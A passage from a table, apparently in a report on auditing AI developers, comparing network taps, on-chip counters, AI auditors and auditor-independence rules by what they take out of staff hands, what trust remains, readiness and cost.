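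| Network taps and re-runs | Staff can't change a record after the event | Staff store the data and maintain the equipment | A working draft, with some parts unbuilt | Low if the devices work |
| Counters built into chips | Engineers no longer supply the utilisation | The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and its security | Several years away | Low |
| AI auditors | Staff do less of the searching | The company may supply, host or instruct the AI | Uncertain, according to Baker and colleagues in 2025 | Low if the erasure is reliable |
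| Waiting periods and disclosure rules | None, because they address the auditor's own ties | All of it | Standard in finance | None |
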